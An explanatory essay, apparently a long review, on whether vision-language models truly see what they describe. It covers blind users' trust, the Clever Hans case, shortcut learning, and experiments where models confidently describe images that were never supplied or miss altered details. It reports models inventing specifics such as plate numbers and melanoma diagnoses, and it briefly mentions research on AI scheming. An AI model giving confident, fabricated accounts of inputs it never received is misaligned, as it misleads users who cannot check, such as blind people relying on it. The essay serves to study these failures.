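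The app first described each photograph in one sentence, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained nothing the photograph didn't support. Its answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of the 549 that the photographs could settle, it got 22.2% wholly or partly wrong. For questions about text and graphics, the figure was 34.6%, including errors about medication doses. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but blind users still have trouble noticing the ones that remain.

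Each trust rating covered both the description and the conversation, so the ratings can't show whether people trusted the descriptions more than the answers. Low ratings typically followed errors that someone noticed right away. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mould on it, and the app answered that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould. Without the friend, the participant might well have given the same answer a high rating.

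Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, looked for a way for blind people to spot errors without sighted help. They asked 15 blind or low-vision people to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine difficult pictures. Participants had a single description for some pictures and, for the others, summaries of where nine descriptions, three from each of three models, agreed and disagreed. Participants flagged 0.53 claims per picture with a single description and 2.62 with the summaries, 4.9 times as many.

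This count includes false alarms and matters of opinion. Participants caught only 7 claims that were false with single descriptions, and 63 with the summaries. But nine descriptions usually contain more false claims than one, so participants also had more to catch, and neither ratio measures how much better they became at detecting a given error. The change in confidence is easier to interpret. Rated reliability fell from 5.78 out of 7 for a single description to 3.93 for the summaries, so people considered a description much more reliable when they couldn't see how differently it might have turned out.

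Because people had only one description, they judged it by how it was written. They flagged 24 claims, 13 of them for missing detail and 5 for tentative language. One participant found the description of a bar chart very reliable because it didn't say "perhaps", although the chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors.

None of these experiments isolated the effect of fluency. Steyvers and colleagues varied length and stated confidence, MacLeod and colleagues varied only stated confidence, and Chen and colleagues varied the number of descriptions and their presentation. Researchers would need to compare a smooth and an awkward version of the same description, with the same claims, length and stated confidence, much as McGlone and Tofighbakhsh did with sayings. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much people trust modern descriptions because they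 read well, and how much because they are detailed, usually right or impossible to check.

### Careful users who blame themselves

Regular users of these apps are often careful. For *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind or low-vision people, whose attitude they call "calibrated skepticism". The participants used AI for low-stakes tasks but preferred to ask a person about medical or financial matters. They found answers easiest to check when they already knew something about the subject and so needed the answer least.

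A team that included some of the same researchers found similar habits in interviews with six users (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*). One would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Another scanned the barcode first and then checked whether the AI's description matched. The 26 blind people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) tried out apps in familiar settings and compared results across apps and devices.

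A barcode is a better check than repeated photographs because it is independent of the model's description. One of the six took several photographs and believed "bottle" if it came up three times. Models tend to repeat their mistakes about a picture, as Zheng and colleagues found, so three matching answers are weaker evidence than three independent ones, although a new camera angle should help somewhat.

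Sakib and colleagues also found that users often blamed themselves for the AI's errors. "It's garbage in, garbage out," said one, who attributed failures to bad lighting or holding the camera at the wrong distance. This is sometimes true, since blind people's photographs are often blurry or poorly framed. But someone who always explains errors this way goes beyond trusting the model's descriptions and assumes that it sees as well as a person would when the photograph is good. They will never discover that the model makes mistakes with good photographs too.

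### From good language to a mind

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes a more general version of this step, the fallacy that anything good at language must also be good at thinking. The paper distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in real situations. A well-formed sentence about a beach demonstrates formal competence, while producing the right sentence for a particular photograph also takes some functional competence. We are used to speakers who have both, so we naturally take one as a sign of the other.

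The paper uses ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, to show how little a program has to do before people treat it as if it understands them. In its best-known role, as a psychotherapist, ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and used simple rules to turn parts of the sentence into a reply. If someone mentioned their mother, it could ask for more about their family without any information about what a family is. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

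Conversation encourages readers to mistake fluent description for humanlike sight because each reply fits what the user has just said. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found that people ascribe beliefs and intentions to artificial systems even while acknowledging that the systems don't have them. They did so most reliably when a system produced language and responded to their input. Image-description apps now do both. One user Sakib and colleagues interviewed liked to ask questions such as "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and gave an example of a reply, which was that, "looking closer", the shirt was actually maroon.

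That phrase suggests a second look. But in the basic design, the language model receives the same image vectors as before, together with the user's question, and the doubt in the question may alone make a different answer more likely. Some newer systems can enlarge part of a picture, so the phrase may be accurate for them. The user can't tell from the words which of these happened.

Many people go further and attribute conscious experience to chatbots. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports a survey in which most US participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models, and those more familiar with AI did so more. Technical experts can also make this attribution. In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and expert observers had made a comparable mistake about a horse long before. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*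 acknowledges that some talk of chatbots' minds is probably just play, but argues that a significant number of users may mean it.

The cues that make a chatbot seem conscious differ from those that make it seem reliable. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression mattered more for perceived consciousness than apparent knowledge did, although the same cue had opposite effects on different people. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* lists phrases such as "I might be wrong" among the cues that make a system seem more conscious. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" made people less confident in the answer. The same kind of hedge can therefore lower trust while strengthening the impression of a mind, so a trust rating of 3.76 out of 5 is very weak evidence about whether blind users think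 an app sees as people do.

Perceived consciousness isn't quite the right measure either, because someone could think that a model sees a scene in a humanlike way without thinking that it feels anything. The trust studies didn't ask about this, but some participants in the interviews by MacLeod and colleagues showed what they assumed when they explained the software's errors. After learning that the "broccoli" in one picture was really spinach, a participant said "No wonder he was confused", since both are green. Before hearing what the tennis picture showed, another participant would have understood if the racquet turned out to be a badminton paddle or a beach ball. Someone with a poor view of the scene might make mistakes like these, but would hardly mistake two statues for a tennis player, as the software did. Both participants accepted that the software could be wrong, but expected it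 to make the kind of mistakes a person would.

A sighted reader can check a description against the picture, but this doesn't test the assumption that the model sees as people do. Checking may even reinforce that assumption, because each correct description seems like more evidence for it. A more direct test would show people a model's good descriptions and ask them to predict which new pictures it will get wrong. Those who assume humanlike sight should expect errors on pictures that are dark, cluttered or taken from far away, and should be surprised by errors on pictures that people find easy.

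## How far does the comparison with Clever Hans hold?

In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer arithmetic questions, and many concluded that he could count. They reasoned much like a reader who takes a good image description as proof of humanlike sight. AI researchers now use the horse's name for any system that gets right answers in the wrong way, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) extends the comparison to machine-written explanations. Most of what we know about the case comes from *Clever Hans* (1911) by Pfungst, the psychologist who solved it.

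### An honest owner and a careful commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans much as he would have taught a child, with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. He showed the horse to visitors daily. Hans answered mainly by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to spell words, give the dates of weekdays and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Hans could answer other people's questions when von Osten was away, which made a secret code between horse and owner seem unlikely.

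Von Osten was almost certainly sincere. He never charged admission, he refused an offer of 30,000 to 60,000 marks a month from a vaudeville company, and he asked for a scientific investigation. But he had an explanation for every failure. He said that Hans was stubborn or in a bad mood, or that Hans had noticed the questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for him and played games. So Hans's admirers had already explained away the most important piece of evidence, which was that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

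In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people examined Hans. The commission included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They looked for deliberate tricks and found none. They also ruled out unintentional signals of the kinds then known, and recommended a proper investigation. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, although the commission hadn't said so.

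One of its tests nearly revealed how Hans did it. Someone gave Hans a number while von Osten was out of the yard. Von Osten then came back and asked the horse to calculate with it, but Hans usually tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst later suggested that people in the yard still had the number in mind and gave it away.

### Pfungst's experiments

Pfungst and Stumpf tested Hans in a tent in the courtyard that October and November. In the basic experiment, Pfungst or von Osten asked a question to which nobody present knew the answer. For example, they showed Hans a card with a number that only he could see. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. They alternated these trials with ordinary ones so that tiredness or a bad mood couldn't explain the difference in results.

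| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst put large blinkers on Hans to find out how he was getting the answers. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. In another 11 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner.

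Smaller blinkers had given a much less clear result. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely couldn't see the questioner, but in 72% of the 39 in which he might have. Von Osten counted the uncertain trials as blind, which would make Hans right about half the time without seeing the questioner. Results from a control that lets some of the cue through can therefore look like proof of the ability.

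Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Two observers with stopwatches found that the jerk usually came before the horse's reaction, by an estimated 0.3 seconds. Hans could respond even when the questioner's back was turned, so he didn't need to see the person's face, although later accounts sometimes say he read faces.

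Pfungst could also control Hans's answers. He asked for 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he leaned further forward, Hans tapped faster. This explained why the horse seemed to hurry through large numbers, which admirers had taken as a sign of intelligence. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part, tapping while 25 people concentrated on numbers. All but two made the same kind of involuntary movement, usually less than a millimetre, and none of the 25 worked out what he was looking for.

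Nobody disputed that Hans usually gave the right answer. But when the questioner knew the answer, a horse that could do arithmetic and a horse that could read posture would tap the same number. Each correct answer therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and even thousands of them could not distinguish the two explanations. When the questioner didn't know the answer, a horse that could read numbers should still have been right about 98% of the time. Hans was not, so Pfungst could reject the hypothesis that he read numbers before knowing what the cue was.

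### A classifier that read the copyright tag

The best-known early case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an image classifier based on an older technique, Fisher vectors, using photographs from Pascal VOC. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above others, was 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

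The researchers then made heatmaps of how much each part of a picture contributed to the decision. The network relied on the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older classifier relied on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and for years nobody had noticed. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output changed very little. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier classified the picture as a horse.

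The heatmaps suggested a cue, as Pfungst's observations of von Osten had done, and the edits confirmed it. But the tag can't explain the classifier's whole score, because most of the horse photographs didn't have one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the heatmaps into groups, they found that the classifier also used the horse and rider, or hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. So even in this famous example, the classifier used the animal itself and useful context as well as an irrelevant cue. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising some aeroplanes by the plain blue strips that the software had added to make the pictures square.

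One reason for such shortcuts is what *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls "simplicity bias". When several features predict the right label, a network tends to learn the simple ones first, and if those work well enough, training does little to make it learn the others.

### What corresponds to the posture and the blinkers?

For an image-describing model, the picture corresponds to the arithmetic problem, and the wording of the question and the regularities of the test correspond to the questioner's posture. The question "What colour is the surfboard?" implies that the picture contains a surfboard. If nearly every dog in a test has four legs, a model can usually give the right number of legs without using the picture.

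| Clever Hans | Image-describing model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic problem | Picture |
| Questioner's posture | Wording of the question, regularities of the test |
| Blinkers | Withheld image |
| Signal for the wrong number | Altered image that makes the usual answer wrong |

Blinkers removed the cue but left the problem, so Hans's failure was evidence that he had relied on the cue. Withholding the image from a model instead removes the evidence and leaves the cues, so success suggests that the model relies on them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a medical example in which researchers covered the lungs in chest X-rays and some models still classified COVID-19 as well as before. In a similar test of vision-language models, *Chimera* (2025) found that open models, especially smaller ones, could partly rely on the wording of the questions and answer options.

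However, a correct answer without the image shows only that the cues are enough to produce it. The model might still use the image when it has one. A person can guess that an unseen dog has four legs, and can also look at the dog and count. To find out which source determines the answer, researchers have to create a case where the image and the cues lead to different answers, as Pfungst did with the horse when he asked for 13 and signalled 20. For a model, they could use a picture of a dog with five legs.

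### Where the parallel breaks down

Hans got each answer from a person who knew it. He could therefore answer almost any question his questioner could, however unusual, but he failed when nobody knew the answer. A model's cues come from its training data and the text it is given, and they supply the usual answer. They can help even when the user knows nothing about the picture, but they fail when the picture is unusual.

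Blind people who photograph things they can't see therefore repeat part of Pfungst's experiment, because they often don't know what is in the picture and so can't hint at it. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the app usually described a photograph accurately before the user had asked anything. A system could hardly do that for people's own photographs from the language prior alone, unless its descriptions were extremely vague. The model must be getting information from the image, so a pure Clever Hans explanation of these descriptions is wrong. Users can still give cues during the conversation, though, as with the doubtful question about the red shirt.

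The second half of the usual story, that Hans turned out not to be clever, is also misleading. Hans reliably noticed movements that a circus manager had missed while looking for tricks. Pfungst's experiments replaced one explanation of the horse's success with another that still involved a remarkable skill. Similarly, when a model guesses that there is a fork beside a plate, the guess doesn't show that it detected one, but knowing where forks usually are may be part of having the concept of a fork.

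Finally, Hans got nearly all answers right or nearly all wrong, whereas a model can use the text and the image together. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, with and without extended reasoning, on figures that make equal things look unequal. When the question asked for the physical fact, Haiku without reasoning gave the illusory answer 13% of the time, and the other three versions did so at most 3% of the time. When the question asked how the figure looked, the illusory answers returned, and the four versions gave them 71% to 89% of the time even when the question had already stated the true answer.

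Changing the wording changed the answer while the picture stayed the same. This doesn't by itself indicate a shortcut, although it resembles Hans, because asking how something looks is different from asking how it is. People also say that two lines look unequal after learning that they are equal. A better test is whether the answers depended on the figure. When the true answer was stated, they depended on it in 16 of the 25 illusions for Sonnet with reasoning, but in only 6 for Haiku without reasoning. The same model may therefore answer from the picture in one case and mostly from something else in another.

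### Too much credit and too little

Stumpf and Pfungst drew different conclusions from Hans's failure. Stumpf thought that the lack of any trace of conceptual thought after four years of patient teaching supported the old view that animals lack it, at least up to hoofed animals. Pfungst was more careful, pointing out that Hans was a domesticated horse who had led a dull and isolated life, and that nobody had yet suggested a suitable way to detect conceptual thought in animals. He concluded that its existence in animals was unproven, and left open whether those closest to humans have traces of it.

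Voudouris and colleagues apply this caution to AI. They use Hans to warn against giving a system too much credit, but they worry equally about giving it too little. Language models, for example, have seemed bad at adding large numbers, partly because they received common numbers such as "100" as single tokens and so couldn't read a long number digit by digit as a person would. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

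Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, which is what it shows in a given test. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* argues that researchers have neglected this distinction and calls for "species-fair" tests. A model that receives a shrunken photograph may miss a small fork even if it has a good concept of forks. It would be fairer to compare it with people who see the same shrunken photograph.

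Comparative psychology has traditionally been stricter about crediting animals with too much than with too little. In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. He later added that the higher explanation is acceptable if independent evidence shows that the animal has the faculty. In Hans's case, the canon favoured cue-reading over arithmetic from the start, but it couldn't show which explanation was true.

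The canon is hard to apply to AI models because it is unclear which process is lower. Guessing "surfboard" from the text may draw on a very large language model, while detecting a surfboard by its shape may take only a small part of a vision encoder. In terms of Bayes' rule, following the canon means starting with a low probability that a model has shared concepts. That is reasonable for someone who has seen only ordinary captions. But if being able to imagine a simpler process is always enough reason not to infer shared concepts, no test result could raise that probability.

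There is still a good reason for caution. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against people with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that researchers in both fields have been prone to motivated reasoning, though it doesn't claim that such scheming is impossible or even unlikely. It also argues that a sincere worry about powerful AI can contribute to motivated reasoning. Von Osten was sincere too, and his commitment to one idea made him worse at noticing evidence against it.

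The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, describes a bias in the other direction, "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Critics complain that neural networks need too much data, that tiny changes to an image fool them, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they exploit loopholes instead of solving the problem. Buckner replies that human learning also uses more examples than we tend to think, that human decisions are opaque too, and that people are notorious for exploiting loopholes. He sets language aside and doesn't try to show that networks are deeply similar to people, so his argument supports fairer comparisons more than it supports any particular view of image descriptions.

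People also take cues from the wording of questions. In 1975, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed people a film of a car accident and asked about a broken headlight that wasn't in it. People were more likely to report seeing it when asked about "the" broken headlight than when asked about "a" broken headlight. So if a model describes an absent object after a leading question, this alone doesn't show that it lacks human concepts.

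Buckner's objection has less force when people take the same test and pass. In *CounterCount* (2026), people counted correctly in about 98% of altered pictures, while models averaged 54% even after a warning that some pictures were unrealistic. The test therefore doesn't hold models to an inflated standard, although they may have failed for more than one reason.

Psychologists also run this kind of control experiment on humans. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a post based on a 2025 conference lecture, describes a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful individuals. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, but never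 after being pushed down. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies' choices split evenly. The original study's first author disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. This is strong evidence against the preference reported in 2007, but babies might still be able to tell helping from hindering even if they don't reach for the helper.

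## What do models say when the image is missing or altered?

A missing-image test leaves a vision-language model with only the cues in the text, whereas Pfungst's blinkers took the cues away from Hans. When Antol and colleagues published a large set of questions about pictures in 2015, a model given only the questions answered about half of them correctly, compared with 58% for their best model with images. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues made guessing harder by pairing each question with two similar pictures that required different answers.

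### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often current models describe images that don't exist. They put together Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images, with ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and handwriting. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any images and without mentioning that the images were missing. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither pointed out that the image was missing nor expressed any doubt.

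On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Developers who test vision-language models often instruct them to base all statements on the visual evidence. This instruction raised most of the models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%.

The models invented very specific details. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number as BYR 3342 and the size of a crowd as exactly 98. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered kidney and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the structures that supposedly identified the tissue. Asked to name the planet or moon in the same missing image, one model answered Mars, another Saturn and a third the Moon.

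The exact rates depend on how the answers were scored and which interface was used. GPT-5 counted an answer as a mirage unless it expressed doubt or mentioned the missing image, so a confident answer in general terms would also have counted. The researchers tested the models through the interfaces for software developers. In the ordinary chat apps, models pointed out the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message raised mirage rates to similar levels.

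Asadi and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards a model for the right answer whether or not it used the image. If nearly all the questions about images in a model's training came with images, the model had little opportunity to learn to ask where a missing image was, as a person would.

### Diagnoses without a patient

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart tracing, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, without supplying any images. They asked about each one 200 times, telling the model that there was one attachment. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, and the model often gave no diagnosis. But diseases were more common overall, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

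This bias probably comes from the language prior. Medical images in journals and textbooks mostly show diseases, so a disease is a good guess about how the accompanying text continues, but a poor guess about the mole of someone who is merely worried. If that person's photograph fails to upload, the model may diagnose melanoma without indicating that it never received the picture. The danger is greater in systems where one model passes its findings to another, because a person may never see that the image is missing.

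### How much of a test score needs the image?

Developers usually support their claims about a model's vision with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six such benchmarks with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models' average scores were between 0.7 and 0.8, and medical benchmarks tended to have the highest scores.

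The MicroVQA benchmark has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them correctly without the images (456 questions) and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score is the ratio of the two, 43.8/61.5, or 0.71. The score overstates what the text contributes, because each question has five options and random guessing would get 20% right. A model that guessed at random without the images and answered perfectly with them would still have a mirage score of 0.2. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's results gives 23.8/41.5, or about 0.57.

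| Model | MicroVQA without images | With images | Mirage score | Mirage score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy that images added, but their own results for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a benchmark for medical experts, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points. With images, it was also the most accurate of the three models, so high accuracy with images doesn't always go with high accuracy without them.

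A model may still use an image when it could have guessed the answer without it, so GPT-5.1's mirage score of 0.57 doesn't mean that 57% of its success with the images came from the text. 650 of the MicroVQA questions ask for a hypothesis or an experiment, and a good biologist could probably answer some of these from the wording alone. Models may also have learned the patterns of particular benchmarks. The instructions named the benchmark, and this improved Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

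Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues conclude that a model that proceeds as if there were an image picks up cues that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. But the added instruction also asked the model to write down its reasons, which may be a simpler explanation for the drop. In either case, designers who rely on the model's knowing guesses will miss some questions it can answer without the image.

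### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model specifically to guess. They took a small text-only model, a three-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to visual findings, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

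The model probably hadn't memorised the test questions, because Alibaba released it about nine months before the benchmark came out. It must have learned how the wording of a question and its options reveals the answer. For example, if another AI system wrote the wrong options, they might differ from the right ones in some regular way that people don't notice.

The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence about medical skill, because the radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. But it does show that a high score on this benchmark isn't proof that a model reads X-rays. The comparison doesn't show that the leading vision-language models were guessing, since they may have used the X-rays and made mistakes, as the radiologists did.

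### Why a cleaned-up test can push scores below chance

For benchmarks with this problem, Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean. Each model first answers all the questions without the images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models on the remaining questions with the images included. For GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, this removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images was 61.5% before the removal and 15.4% on the 240 questions left.

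That is less than the 20% expected from random guessing, but B-Clean would produce such scores even on a benchmark with no cues, so they don't show that the images made the model worse. Suppose three models each pick one of five options at random. The probability that all three miss a question is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so B-Clean deletes almost half the questions because of lucky guesses. Every model guessed wrong on the questions that remain. A model that repeats its guesses when it gets the images will score 0% on these questions, and one that guesses afresh will score about 20%. A model that can't interpret the images well and sometimes repeats its guesses will score in between.

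B-Clean also removes evidence that models use images. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions correctly, but only about 37 of those were among the 240 questions that B-Clean kept. The other 604 were deleted. GPT-5.1 had answered 456 questions correctly without images, so it got at least 148 of the deleted questions right only with the image. B-Clean deleted these because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without images. It would be better to ask each question without images several times, with the options in a different order, and delete only those that models get right more often than chance.

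The results for MMMU-Pro are much more favourable to the models. B-Clean left 428 of the benchmark's 1,730 questions, none of which any of the three models had answered correctly without images. With images, the models answered 67% to 73% of them correctly, while random guessing would get at most about 25%. This is strong evidence that the models get useful information from images. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, or that all high benchmark scores are invalid.

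They recommend B-Clean only for comparing a particular set of models. They note that it changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but the models that swapped places ended up just 2.0 and 1.1 points apart, on 514 and 428 questions. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

### Five-legged pumas and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things to contradict a model's expectations, usually by adding or removing one element. They made a puma with five legs, a chicken with three and an Adidas logo with four stripes. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids of shapes in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

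The five models, all from 2025, included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the main test, their accuracy averaged 17% across the seven kinds of picture, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual answer. They did worst on animals' legs, at 2%. The average accuracy would be about 13% without the test's unaltered illusions, for which the usual answer was correct.

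Most of the alterations changed a number by one, so a model that miscounted by one would often give the usual number. But a model that was just bad at counting should also have made mistakes on ordinary pictures, and these models made none.

When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, the share of usual answers fell from 76% to 35% and accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. The familiar setting had evidently encouraged the usual answer. Accuracy rose only about half as much as the share of usual answers fell, so many of the new answers were wrong in other ways. The models seem to have had strong expectations and also counted poorly. Two models with special training in counting did better on the altered pictures with their backgrounds intact, but still averaged only 36%.

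Another of the researchers' tests bears on whether such models are "blind" or "silenced". They trained a simple classifier on the output of models' vision encoders, and it was 95% accurate at counting legs. If the encoders record the extra leg, the language side must be failing to use that information. But an image generator had added the extra legs, and if it left other traces in the pictures, the classifier could have detected those instead.

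People can miss such changes too. Under a time limit, their accuracy on these pictures ranged from about 45% to 96%. Telling the models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image made little difference. On some of the questions, the models' accuracy rose to about 40% as they reasoned longer, and then fell.

### Illusions that aren't there

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tests whether models that report a visual illusion see it as people do. It uses "illusion-illusions", pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain none. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Ullman's version keeps the arrowheads, but one line really is much longer. Another picture shows an ordinary duck instead of the well-known drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit.

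Ullman made ten illusion-illusions and tested eight models on them. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, responded to real illusions much as people do, but they also treated most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When Ullman began the question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the illusion-illusions this way. They even treated some plain control images as illusions. The other five models did poorly on most of the pictures, including the controls. Ullman concludes that the models' humanlike answers to real illusions probably came from matching them to similar pictures in their training data.

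His experiment was small, and the models are now old. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* used 300 new drawings to test Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Each of its 25 illusions came in a normal version, a reversed version and a control. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the arrowheads make the other line look longer. When Sonnet answered that one of the lines looked longer, in either version, it always chose the one that looks longer to people. Recognising the figure wouldn't be enough to do this, because the line that looks longer changes between versions. Sonnet also noticed real differences of 10% in the control drawings at least 99% of the time.

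But both models reported some illusions that weren't there. In the Kanizsa figure, notched shapes make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. When the researcher turned the notches outwards, so that people would see no triangle, the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. Controls for three other figures produced similar results, which suggests that the models recognised the famous figures and gave the usual answers.

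Another part of this experiment tested whether the models followed the text or the picture. The question falsely stated that one side was slightly larger, always the side opposite to the illusion, and then asked which looked larger. When the models chose a side, they chose the illusion's side 81% to 87% of the time. On the controls, where neither side looked larger, Sonnet chose the side in the false statement 84% of the time. So the answers usually matched the text only when the picture favoured neither side. A sensible observer who trusted the questioner might answer the same way.

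### The object or the scene?

A model can depend on the image without depending on the part that the question is about. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, studied this mainly with the yes-or-no questions of POPE. They deleted a random 75% of the image vectors before they reached the language model, which lowered the accuracy of two models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5, by only about 3%. When they removed the image entirely, the accuracy of all seven models fell nearly to chance, so the models needed the image, but apparently very little of it.

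This result is less surprising than it sounds because the encoder mixes information from different patches, so a quarter of the vectors may still cover the whole scene. POPE also only tests whether an object is present. Lan and colleagues therefore altered the pictures themselves, using questions whose correct answer was "yes". They made three versions, with the object's exact shape blacked out, a box around it blacked out, or the object replaced by an unrelated one using Gemini 3. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

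| Model | Original picture | Object blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| InternVL3-8B | 97% | 80% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The models' frequent "yes" answers for blacked-out objects may be reasonable, because a black shape with the outline of a dog is good evidence of a dog, and a person might also answer "yes". Replacing the objects is a better test, because the correct answer is then "no", provided that Gemini 3 replaced every object of that kind in the picture. The models still answered "yes" 27% to 63% of the time.

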